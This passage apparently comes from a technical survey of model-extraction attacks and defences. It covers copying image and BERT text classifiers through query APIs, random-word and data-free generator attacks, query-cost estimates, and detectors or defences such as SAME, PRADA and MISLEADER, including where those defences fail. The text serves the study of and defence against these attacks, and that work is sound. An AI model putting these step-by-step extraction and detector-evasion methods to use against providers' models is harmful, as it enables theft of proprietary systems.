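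Receiving only the top label (a hard label) instead of probabilities reduced the substitute's accuracy most when the target had many classes. Atli and colleagues suggest that a hard label leaves out more of what the target computed when there are more classes. They describe the loss as low or zero on the three targets with fewer classes, but the substitute for one of these, CIFAR-10, lost 17.5 points. Orekondy and colleagues had found a milder effect on Caltech-256, where substitutes trained on hard labels kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy achieved with full probabilities. Substitutes kept 91% with the two highest probabilities, 96% with the top five, and 99% with probabilities rounded to two decimals. Truncating or rounding the probabilities therefore gives a provider little protection unless it returns only the label. Copycat CNN succeeded with hard labels, but it sent over 30 times as many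 images as Atli and colleagues did, and two of its three local targets had few classes (seven for facial expressions and two for crosswalks).

Atli and colleagues trained two targets from scratch, a five-layer network for traffic signs and a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10, while the attacker still started from pretrained weights. The traffic-sign target had 91.5% accuracy and its ResNet-34 substitute only 54.5%. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 84.5% and 61.4%. Mismatched architectures do not explain most of this gap. When the targets were pretrained, changing only the substitute's architecture, to VGG-16, lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The targets trained from scratch also differed in depth and training method, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but it suggests that the high scores in Knockoff Nets owed much to the target and substitute sharing a pretrained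 starting point. Neither group reports results for an attacker without pretrained weights in these comparisons.

The attack worked poorly when the query data was narrow. Atli and colleagues used the retinal scans to query the other four targets, and the substitutes' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%. The collection has over 85,000 training images, so having too few images is probably not the main problem. Gaps in coverage also hurt the attack when the queries came from ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 target labelled few of the photographs "horse" or "deer", and the substitute was 17 points less accurate than the target on horses and 11 points less accurate on deer, but only 2 points less accurate on automobiles.

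None of these tests varied only the class overlap. The traffic-sign result comes closest to showing that overlap is unnecessary, since Atli and colleagues count no common classes between GTSRB and ImageNet and the substitute still reached 94.8%. The variety of images in the pool seems to matter more than whether it contains the target's classes, at least when the target is pretrained and returns probabilities.

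### Detecting unusual queries

Queries unrelated to the target's task, such as photographs of teapots sent to a bird classifier, should be easy to detect. Atli and colleagues built a filter that classifies each query as in-distribution or out-of-distribution before it reaches the target. The filter is a pretrained 101-layer network with a new final layer, trained to separate the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Because it classifies each image separately, an attacker cannot evade it by spreading queries over many accounts.

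They tested the filter with 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as attack queries and the target's test images as ordinary queries. It sorted both kinds correctly 99% of the time for Diabetic-5 and traffic signs, 96% for CIFAR-10 and 93% for CUBS-200. On Caltech-256, whose everyday objects look much like ImageNet's, it caught only 63% of attack queries and passed only 56% of ordinary ones. The rates hardly changed when the attacker used OpenImages, which the filter had not been trained on. Three existing methods for detecting out-of-distribution images mostly did worse. When set to pass 95% of ordinary CUBS-200 images, the best of them caught 43% of attack queries.

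Even 93% may be too low for a busy service. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 queries come from an attacker. The bird filter would flag 93 of these and also 693 ordinary queries, so about seven out of eight alarms would be false. The test also assumes that honest customers send only clean, in-distribution images, but real customers probably send some odd ones.

Atli and colleagues argue that filtering has a more basic limit, because an attacker who knows the target's task can collect suitable images from public datasets, search engines or data vendors. If these images come from nearly the same distribution as the target's training data, they look like ordinary customers' queries, and no filter that detects unusual images can tell them apart. They expect their own filter to do no better than guessing in the worst case. They did not run this attack, but the filter's poor results on Caltech-256 show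 that it fails as the attacker's images become more like customers' images. They conclude that providers who sell large numbers of cheap queries cannot prevent extraction by a capable attacker, and they recommend more work on watermarks and other ways to identify a stolen copy.

Another detector, Juuti and colleagues' PRADA, records each user's queries and examines the distances between them. Jacobian-based augmentation places each new image a fixed step from an old one, so the distances follow an unusual pattern. Atli and colleagues point out that PRADA was not designed for natural photographs, which do not have this pattern. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *SAME* that an attacker can also divide the queries among several accounts.

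SAME examines single images and needs neither a query log nor a set of sample attack images. Its main part is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an image after part of it has been hidden. The autoencoder trains only on the target's data, so it should rebuild ordinary queries well and unfamiliar ones badly. This does not catch Jacobian-based queries, which stay close to real seeds and are as easy to rebuild as ordinary images. Xie and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary classifier that trains on rebuilt images to match the target's answers. The two classifiers tend to disagree on Jacobian-based queries. If x̃ is the rebuilt image, p(x) the target's probabilities and a(x̃) the auxiliary classifier's, the anomaly score is

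$$S(x) = \alpha\,\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert p(x)-a(\tilde x)\rVert^2,$$

where α balances the two parts. The provider can refuse queries with high scores or make the sender's computer solve a costly puzzle first.

In one test of SAME, the target was trained on MNIST digits and the attacker used digits from EMNIST, a different collection. The reconstruction scores separated the two sets more clearly than a conventional classifier did. SAME may therefore detect some same-task data as well as unrelated data, because collections on the same subject can still differ in style and processing. Fresh images from the target's own distribution would not stand out, so Atli and colleagues' objection applies to SAME too.

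### MISLEADER

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that attack queries look unusual. Its defence replaces the target with a new model that gives everyone the same answers, without trying to identify attackers. These answers should be accurate for ordinary users but hard to learn from.

The provider trains the new model against a simulated attacker. Let p(x) be the original target's probabilities, d(x) the new model's and q(x) the simulated substitute's, and let ℓ measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The training objective is

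$$\min_{d}\,\max_{q}\;\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\ell\big(p(x),d(x)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\,\ell\big(q(x),d(x)\big)\Big].$$

D is the distribution of the training images, and D′ is the same distribution after random crops, flips, colour changes and similar distortions. The distorted images stand in for the attacker's queries, which the provider cannot know in advance. Training alternates between two steps. The simulated substitute learns to match the new model on distorted images, which shrinks the second term. The provider then updates the new model to stay close to the original on clean images but become harder for the substitute to match on distorted ones. β is the weight given to the second aim.

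Cheng and colleagues train three such models with different architectures and average their probabilities. They do this because they found that a substitute copies a single defended model best when the two share an architecture, and no single network has the same architecture as a mixture of three. They also derive error bounds for the method.

The table shows how well Knockoff Nets worked against the defence and how the defence affected accuracy for ordinary users. One of the earlier defences in the comparison is an ensemble of models trained to disagree on out-of-distribution images.

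| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute's accuracy, no defence | 90.18% | 85.39% | 53.04% |
| Substitute's accuracy, best earlier defence | 45.78% | 59.18% | 34.67% |
| Substitute's accuracy, MISLEADER | 40.35% | 54.85% | 28.76% |
| Ordinary users' accuracy, no defence | 98.91% | 94.91% | 76.71% |
| Ordinary users' accuracy, MISLEADER | 98.93% | 95.46% | 78.15% |

The copies became much worse, but the classifier's accuracy for ordinary users did not fall. It rose slightly on the two harder datasets, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the ensemble. The ensemble requires more computation because the provider has to train three models and run all of them on every query.

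It is less clear whether the defence works against in-distribution queries, the case it was meant for. Cheng and colleagues describe the Knockoff Nets queries as similar to the target's training data, but they do not name the images. Most of their other experiments use data-free attacks, whose synthetic queries are far from the training distribution. They also criticise earlier defences for assuming out-of-distribution queries, yet the strongest of those defences came within 4 to 6 points of theirs in the table. Those defences would probably have done worse if the test queries had closely matched the training data.

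MISLEADER cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy from 87.36% to 40.70% against a data-free attack that used probabilities, but only from 84.67% to 71.04% against one that used hard labels alone. The two attacks differ in other ways, including their query budgets, but there is good reason to expect less protection against hard-label attacks. A defence that keeps ordinary users' answers accurate has to give the right class for nearly all in-distribution images, whoever sends them. An attacker with many such images could discard the probabilities and train on labels that are about 95% correct for CIFAR-10. That attacker would be using the target mainly to label data, which Shafran and colleagues examine. Cheng and colleagues did not report testing this attack, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

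## Copying text classifiers with random words

In the image experiments by Atli and colleagues, extraction worked much better when the target and substitute both started from pretrained weights. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) used the same advantage to copy text models, and many of its queries were random strings of words. For example, the target sentiment classifier gave "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection" a 76.54% probability of being negative. A substitute trained on such answers was nearly as accurate as the target on real film reviews.

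### Tasks and queries

The main experiments used BERT-large, a 24-layer language network. Google trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text, then released it to the public. BERT turns each word of an input into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. To build a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The attacker fine-tunes another copy of BERT on the target's answers.

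Krishna and colleagues trained four targets, named here after their training datasets:

- SST2 labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative.
- MNLI takes two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither.
- SQuAD takes a paragraph and a question, and picks out the words in the paragraph that answer the question.
- BoolQ takes a paragraph and a yes-or-no question.

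The attacker had no examples from these datasets and built both types of query from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Random queries were strings of words drawn from the collection's vocabulary. Wikipedia queries were either paragraphs from the articles or sentences from them with rare words replaced.

Three of the tasks need two inputs, so Krishna and colleagues used simple rules to make the second input from the first. For entailment, they copied the first sentence and replaced three of its words at random. For question answering, they drew words from the paragraph and put a starter such as "what" in front, so the questions were nonsense even when the paragraphs were real.

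### Scores and costs

In the main comparison, the attacker sent as many queries as the target had training examples. The table gives scores on real examples of each task. Krishna and colleagues estimated the costs from Google's prices for language services, extrapolating for tasks that Google's services did not cover.

| Target | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Substitute, random words | Substitute, Wikipedia text |
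|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% |

F1 gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. If P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and R the share of the correct answer's words that the model found, then

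$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the correct answer is "heavy rain in December" and a model answers "heavy rain", then P = 1 and R = 0.5, so F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the scale in the table.

Random words came closest to real text on sentiment, where a substitute trained on them scored only 1.3 points lower than one trained on Wikipedia sentences. But training on random words took more queries to do this well. With a tenth of the standard budget, the substitute scored 75.9% with random words and 89.6% with Wikipedia sentences. On SQuAD, the gap was 7 F1 points at the standard budget and 3.6 at ten times that budget (85.8 for random words and 89.4 for Wikipedia text).

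Both types of query worked less well on entailment, and extra queries hardly helped. The best scores at any query budget were 78.5% for random words and 79.7% for Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia text probably offered little advantage because the second sentence of each pair was artificial in both cases.

Extraction failed most clearly on BoolQ. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%, and the Wikipedia substitute scored 66.8%, only a third of the way from that baseline to the target's accuracy. With 50 times as many queries, it got three quarters of the way.

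Krishna and colleagues tried hard labels on three tasks, and they lowered the accuracy of the Wikipedia substitutes by less than one point on each. These tasks have only two or three classes, which fits the finding by Atli and colleagues that hard labels hurt most when there are many classes.

The substitutes learned the task reasonably well but matched the target much less closely on nonsense than on real text. For SQuAD, the Wikipedia substitute matched the target's answers with an F1 of 86.6 on real questions but only 59.2 on new queries of the type it had trained on. The random-word substitute's scores were 78.1 and 50.5.

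The attack also depends on the target answering whatever it receives. Krishna and colleagues tested a version of SQuAD in which the model can mark a question as unanswerable. The target marked 97.2% of random queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries this way. On real questions that had answers, the substitute trained on random words scored 26.6 F1, compared with 82.1 for the target.

### Which nonsense was useful

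Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random starting conditions, to find out which queries were most useful for training a substitute. The targets gave similar answers to real questions they had not trained on, with an average F1 of 90.4 between pairs. Agreement fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random ones, though all five targets gave the same answer to some nonsense queries. Substitutes trained on the queries with the most agreement consistently beat those trained on the same number of randomly chosen queries, and those trained on the queries with the least agreement did worst.

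Krishna and Papernot (2020), in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, suggest that the queries on which different versions of the target agree are the closest to the real data. They add that selecting queries this way is not a practical attack, because the attacker would need several versions of the target and a large pool of answers to choose from.

The useful queries still made little sense to people. Three volunteers answered questions on which all five models agreed. Their answers exactly matched the models' answers 23% of the time for Wikipedia queries and 22% for random ones, compared with 77% correct answers on real SQuAD questions. The volunteers said they had mostly looked for words that the question and the paragraph shared.

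The substitute's performance depended heavily on how the queries were built. Removing the question word and question mark from the random SQuAD queries lowered its F1 from 79.1 to 71.0. In a similar comparison, drawing all words equally often, instead of as often as they occur in Wikipedia, lowered F1 by about 8 points. For entailment, pairing two unrelated Wikipedia sentences gave a substitute with 52.0% accuracy, because the target almost never predicted "entailment". Shuffling the words of the first sentence to make the second gave 56.1%, because the target usually predicted "entailment". Replacing three words of the first sentence instead produced a mixture of predictions and an accuracy of 76.0%.

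An attacker who knows these rules already knows something about the task, such as that questions tend to repeat words from the paragraph. The vocabulary can also carry information about the task. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, repeated the entailment attack with random words and got a substitute with 78.6% accuracy. When they drew the words from research papers on COVID-19 instead of Wikipedia, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. They conclude that the queries have to resemble the target's domain, but the drop could also have happened because the target gave mostly the same answer, which was the problem with the unrelated sentence pairs.

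### What pretraining supplies

Random words can work because the substitute already has BERT's features for English. As in Knockoff Nets, the target and the substitute start from the same public parameters, so the substitute mainly needs to learn how the target uses those features.

Random words are also better suited than random pixels to copying a model, because each word carries meaning that BERT can already use, whereas a single pixel gives an image network almost no information. Krishna and Papernot suggest that the closest image equivalent would be a patchwork of small pieces cut from real photographs.

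Krishna and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by changing the substitute's starting point. They trained QANet, a small question-answering network, from scratch with and without GloVe, a public set of pretrained word vectors. They also used XLNet, a pretrained language model that outperformed BERT on many tasks. All four substitutes below copied the same BERT-large target. The percentages are relative to the score the same network reached when trained on SQuAD's own data with correct answers.

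| Substitute's starting point | F1 from SQuAD's own data | F1 from Wikipedia queries | F1 from random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| QANet, no pretraining | 70.6 | 54.0 (76%) | 43.2 (61%) |
| QANet with GloVe | 79.6 | 58.9 (74%) | 55.9 (70%) |
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 86.1 (95%) | 79.1 (87%) |
| XLNet-large | 92.8 | 89.2 (96%) | 80.9 (87%) |

Replacing real data with random words lowered the copy's score by 27.4 points when it had no pretraining and by 11.5 points when it started from BERT. QANet, the model without pretraining, did almost equally well on SQuAD's real questions whether it learned from the correct answers or from BERT's, so the target's answers were not the obstacle. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since QANet is also much smaller than BERT and has a different design, but pretrained word vectors alone raised its score on random queries by 12.7 points.

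A stronger pretrained model helped the attacker more than one that matched the target's. With Wikipedia queries against a SQuAD target built on the 12-layer BERT-base, a BERT-large substitute scored 84.2 F1 and a BERT-base substitute scored 83.0. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for image classifiers and recommends choosing an architecture that suits the attacker's data rather than trying to match the target's.

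Keskar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the substitute's knowledge comes partly from sources other than the target. Their target handled entailment in English only, and their queries were random English words, so the substitute could not have learned Spanish or Urdu from either. But it started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on about 100 languages, and it scored 71.8% on Spanish test sentences and 60.3% on Urdu, compared with 77.0% on English. Guessing would score about 33%.

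The attacker in these experiments had no task data, such as film reviews or reading-comprehension questions, but did have BERT, a model pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing. Some of that writing was close to the target's own data, because BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's paragraphs. The attacker's Wikipedia queries for SQuAD were also nearly in-distribution, apart from their nonsense questions. When Krishna and colleagues substituted SQuAD's own paragraphs and kept the artificial questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 77.1% to 78.1%.

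Oliynyk and colleagues list pretrained models as part of the attacker's knowledge that earlier work on image classifiers had overlooked. Their four data levels do not include this advantage, so two attacks can both be classed as using unrelated data even if only one starts from a model trained on related data.

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, measured the advantage for images. They sent at most 5,000 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned hard labels. A substitute built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, agreed with the target on 77.12% of test images, compared with 64.53% for a ResNet-34 substitute with ordinary ImageNet pretraining.

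Raj and Varma also argue that targets built on large pretrained networks are easier to copy, but their evidence for this is weaker. A large pretrained substitute agreed with a target of its own type on 94.28% of CIFAR-10 images and with a ResNet-18 target on only 73.20%. But the ResNet-18 target was only 80.74% accurate, compared with 82.97% for the substitute, so some of the disagreement came from the target's mistakes. When they fine-tuned every layer of the targets, the substitutes were between 91% and 95% accurate on CIFAR-10 for both types of target.

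Pretrained generators are another hidden source of data. In *StolenLoRA* (2025), the attacker knows only the names of the target's classes. A language model expands the names into detailed descriptions, which the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to create training pictures. The attacker collects no photographs but relies on the vast number used to train the generator.

### Later work on text models

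Later experiments confirmed that related text still has an advantage, especially when queries are scarce. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied four BERT classifiers using the targets' own training texts, product reviews and news articles. For a blog-topic classifier with 97.1% accuracy, the substitutes trained on these sources reached 96.8%, 88.2% and 83.1%, respectively. For a review-sentiment classifier with 85.5% accuracy, all three came within 1.3 points of the target. In transfer attacks, typing errors chosen with a substitute's gradients fooled the four targets 35.5% to 64.9% of the time, even though none of these substitutes had trained on the target's own texts.

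*MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) found that random words did not work well when the attacker had a few hundred queries and saw only hard labels. Random Wikipedia sentences could also fail. A substitute for a hate-speech classifier trained on 191 of them agreed with the target on 45.2% of test examples, worse than a coin toss. Few Wikipedia sentences resemble hate speech, so the target gave nearly all of them the same label. Using another pretrained model to select sentences related to the task, and then removing near-duplicates, raised agreement to 75.8%. The attacker still had no task data, but relied on the second model's knowledge of the task.

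Nobody appears to have repeated the random-word attack on a current model, though a 2026 result suggests that a shared starting point can matter even more than Krishna and colleagues showed. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to count letters and collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. They removed anything about counting letters or spelling, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The effect depended on the training setup, and a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, transferred only when the copy learned from the first model's probabilities as well as its text.

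The scores from the BERT era are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT classifiers choose from a short list of labels or pick words from a paragraph, while commercial language models write free text, and copying them is a different problem. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the target has 70 billion parameters, the substitute starts as a capable 8-billion-parameter assistant, and most of the attacks use real prompts. The 2019 queries are now used mainly to test defences. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) includes such queries among 14 test cases for a method that compares batches of 1,500 queries with ordinary traffic. The method flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches.

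## Copying a model with no real data

The random-word attack on text classifiers worked because the substitute had already learned English from a huge body of writing. In some image attacks, the attacker instead trains the substitute from scratch, and a second network generates every query image. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) developed one of the best-known of these attacks in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. To show why an attacker might need it, they first measured how a copy gets worse as the query images become less like the target's own data.

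### Blending the target's data with other images

The target classified CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each query mixed a CIFAR-10 image x_t with an image x_s from another dataset, pixel by pixel:

$$x = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s.$$

At λ = 0 the attacker sends plain CIFAR-10 images, at λ = 0.5 an equal blend of a CIFAR-10 image and another image, and at λ = 1 only the other image. Truong and colleagues took the other images from SVHN (house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). In both cases, the substitute's accuracy fell as the queries became less like CIFAR-10.

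The size of the drop depended on the other dataset. The table gives results for unmixed images (the two ends of each curve) and for a second target trained on SVHN. The attacker received probabilities and could send at most 50,000 different images from a dataset.

| Images sent to the target | Copy of CIFAR-10 target (95.5% accurate) | Copy of SVHN target (96.2% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
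| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | Not reported |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits | Not reported | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For copying the CIFAR-10 target, CIFAR-100 images worked almost as well as CIFAR-10 images, probably because both datasets are subsets of one larger collection. Truong and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs data similar to the target's training data when the target's task is complex, but not when it is simple. Images of house numbers worked poorly as queries to the CIFAR-10 target, while CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles were enough to copy the house-number target almost perfectly.

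Image variety, as well as task difficulty, may explain this asymmetry. CIFAR-10's photographs are more varied than pictures of digits, and Atli and colleagues had found that narrow query sets produce poor copies. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Because blending changes every query a little, the curve also does not show what happens when an attacker has some real CIFAR-10 images and fills the rest of the query budget with unrelated ones.

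In the Knockoff Nets experiments, the target and substitute shared a pretrained starting point, whereas Kariyappa and colleagues trained their substitutes from random parameters. With CIFAR-10 photographs as queries, the copies reached 92.77% accuracy on house numbers and 89.86% on traffic signs, against 95.25% and 97.43% for the targets. Unrelated photographs can therefore work without pretraining, at least for small images and a target that returns probabilities. MNIST digits were much less useful against a clothing classifier, where the copy reached 47.26% accuracy and the target 91.04%.

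### Training a generator to find disagreement

The data-free attack replaces the query dataset with a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). Training alternates between the generator and the substitute:

1. The generator produces a batch of images, and the target and the substitute both classify them.
2. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its images make the two models disagree more.
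3. The generator produces five new batches, and the substitute trains to match the target's answers on them.
4. The cycle repeats until the query budget runs out.

If p and q are the outputs of the target and the substitute, and ℓ measures how far apart they are, the whole procedure is

$$\min_{q}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\ell\big(p(G(z)),\,q(G(z))\big).$$

Images on which the two models already agree contribute little to the substitute's training, so the generator mostly produces images on which they disagree. The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to imitate a fixed collection of real images. This generator has no such collection, and the most useful images change as the substitute improves. Near the end of an attack on the CIFAR-10 target, the generated images looked nothing like those in CIFAR-10.

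### The loss function and the missing logits

The choice of ℓ turned out to matter a great deal. The usual choice when one network learns from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities. Truong and colleagues instead compared logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. With v_k for the target's logits and s_k for the substitute's, the two losses are

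$$\ell_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},\qquad \ell_1=\sum_k |v_k-s_k|.$$

KL divergence and the ℓ₁ loss behave differently when the substitute is nearly right. Suppose the target gives one of two classes a probability of 60%, and the substitute's estimate improves from 50% to 59%. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to the logits becomes ten times smaller, but the slope of the ℓ₁ loss does not change. The generator trains on these slopes, so its training signal under KL divergence shrinks as the substitute improves. Switching from KL to ℓ₁ raised the substitute's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN.

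Most interfaces return probabilities, so the attacker has to work back to the logits. Taking logarithms nearly does it, because

$$\log p_k = v_k - \log\sum_j e^{v_j},$$

and the last term is the same for every class. The attacker doesn't know that term, but can remove it by subtracting the average of the log-probabilities. This recovers each logit minus the average logit, and in the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the average logit was almost exactly zero.

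For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Their average is −2.14, and subtracting it from each logarithm returns 2, 0 and −2. Without this correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 73.2%.

### Estimating gradients with extra queries

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed. Part of that answer lies inside the target. The attack estimates it by finite differences, which means changing the image slightly in a random direction, querying the target again and measuring whether the disagreement grew. With m random directions u₁ to u_m, the estimate is

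$$\hat\nabla_x \ell = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\ell(x+\varepsilon u_i)-\ell(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i,$$

where d is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image) and ε is a small step, set to 0.001. The attacker then works out how to change the generator's own parameters by ordinary calculation, with no more queries. Estimating those parameters' gradients directly would be far more expensive, because there are millions of them.

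Each image used to train the generator requires m + 1 queries. With five substitute batches for every generator batch, 5/(5 + m + 1) of the queries are used to train the substitute, which is 71% for m = 1 and 31% for m = 10.

A single direction (m = 1) gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, but the attack still reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 10 million queries, compared with 20 million for m = 10. The estimate mainly needs to point towards more disagreement. When Truong and colleagues reversed it at random half of the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

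### Results and rival methods

On SVHN, the finished attack used 2 million queries to produce a copy with 95.2% accuracy, which is 0.99 of the target's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reached 88.1%, or 0.92 of the target's, with 20 million queries, and 89.9% with 30 million. The SVHN result is less impressive because random noise alone had produced a copy with 84.1% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, copies made with noise did no better than guessing, so nearly all of the attack's success there was due to the generator. But 20 million queries is 400 for each image in CIFAR-10's training set, and Truong and colleagues did not count the queries they used to tune the attack.

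Kariyappa and colleagues developed MAZE independently at about the same time. It has the same basic design but uses KL divergence and ten random directions. With batches of 128 images, one generator step and five substitute steps, each cycle uses 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. MAZE also retrains the substitute on earlier queries so that it still matches the target on them as the generator changes. This requires no new queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

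Both attacks need probabilities, because a tiny change to an image almost never changes a hard label. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) avoids this problem by training the generator without the target. The generator learns to imitate a set of stand-in images, which can be computer-drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses. Its loss also rewards it for producing images that the substitute spreads evenly over all the classes. The target only labels the generated images. This method used 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for an earlier hard-label method.

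*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) returned to using disagreement, but measured it between two substitutes. If the substitutes classify an image differently, at least one of them must differ from the target, so the image is worth a query. Training the generator this way requires no queries, and the method works with hard labels. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Target's answers | Queries | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
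|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Probabilities | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Sanyal and colleagues, drawn shapes | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.59% | 91.24% |
| DisGUIDE | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.02% |
| Sanyal and colleagues, drawn shapes | Hard labels | 8 million | 95.59% | 84.51% |
| DisGUIDE | Hard labels | 8 million | 95.54% | 87.93% |

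DisGUIDE's figures are for its two substitute models voting together, which may explain some of its lead. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that the 20-million-query attacks could cost up to $100,000 at commercial prices.

These attacks need far fewer queries when the attacker has a little real data. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE 100 of the target's training images to guide the generator, it needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries, and the copies reached at least 97% of the target's accuracy on all four datasets.

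Real photographs from outside the target's classes can help too. Sanyal and colleagues replaced the drawn shapes with photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 categories that do not appear in CIFAR-10, and the copy's hard-label accuracy rose from 84.51% to 92.06%. House-number photographs gave 84.83%, hardly better than the shapes. The benefit was largest on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, where the target's accuracy was 78.52%. The copy reached 43.56% with drawn shapes and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs.

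### DaST and transfer attacks

The 2016 attack showed that adversarial examples made on even a poor copy can fool the target. In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained substitutes on generated images specifically for transfer attacks. Their generator has a separate branch for each class, which keeps it from producing images of only a few classes.

On CIFAR-10, the DaST substitute was only 25.15% accurate even though the target returned probabilities. Its adversarial examples still transferred about as well as those from a network trained on the target's own training set:

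| Untargeted attack method | Success with a substitute trained on the target's data | Success with the DaST substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 39.10% | 39.63% |
| Basic iterative method | 59.18% | 59.71% |
| Projected gradient descent | 35.40% | 29.10% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9.76% | 13.52% |

The last three methods change the image gradually over many small steps. The comparison slightly favours DaST in two of them, because its changes were on average 17% larger with the basic iterative method and 8% larger with projected gradient descent.

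The substitute's architecture had a greater effect than its data. The target was a VGG-16 network, and the DaST substitute in the table was a ResNet-50. When Zhou and colleagues used VGG-13, which has an architecture similar to the target's, the success rate of the basic iterative method rose to 93.13%, but that of the fast gradient sign method fell to 6.87%. When the target returned only hard labels, the ResNet-50 substitute did clearly worse than the substitute trained on real data in three of the four untargeted tests.

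DaST's best-known result is a 98.35% success rate against a model hosted on Microsoft's Azure service. The model came from an Azure tutorial on MNIST digits and was only 91.93% accurate. The attack took 20 million training queries. Like the 2016 tests on hosted services, this result is weak evidence of how well a company's own model would resist attack.

### Unstable training

A data-free attacker has no real images to test the copy on, which makes it hard to know when to stop the attack (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*). The generator's images change throughout the attack, and the copy's accuracy on real images rises and falls with them. In one DisGUIDE attack on CIFAR-10, the copy was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. Researchers can use the CIFAR-10 test set to identify the better version, which a data-free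 attacker cannot do.

Their own method, MetaDFME, tries to keep the generated images more consistent. It maintains a base generator and, in each cycle, adapts a copy of it for two steps to increase disagreement between two substitutes. The adapted copy makes the queries. The base generator then moves only part of the way towards the adapted one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\hat\theta-\theta),$$

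where θ and θ̂ are the parameters of the base and adapted generators and ϵ sets how far the base moves. The base should therefore keep features that were useful in many cycles. With hard labels and 10 million queries, MetaDFME reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and DisGUIDE 81.82%. MetaDFME's advantage was larger early in the attack. In the second quarter of the query budget, its average accuracy was 76.37% and DisGUIDE's was 61.20%.

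Nguyen and colleagues also found that DisGUIDE's published experiments scale the target's input images to the range the generator produces. They removed this scaling from all their tests because an attacker would rarely know the target's exact input range.

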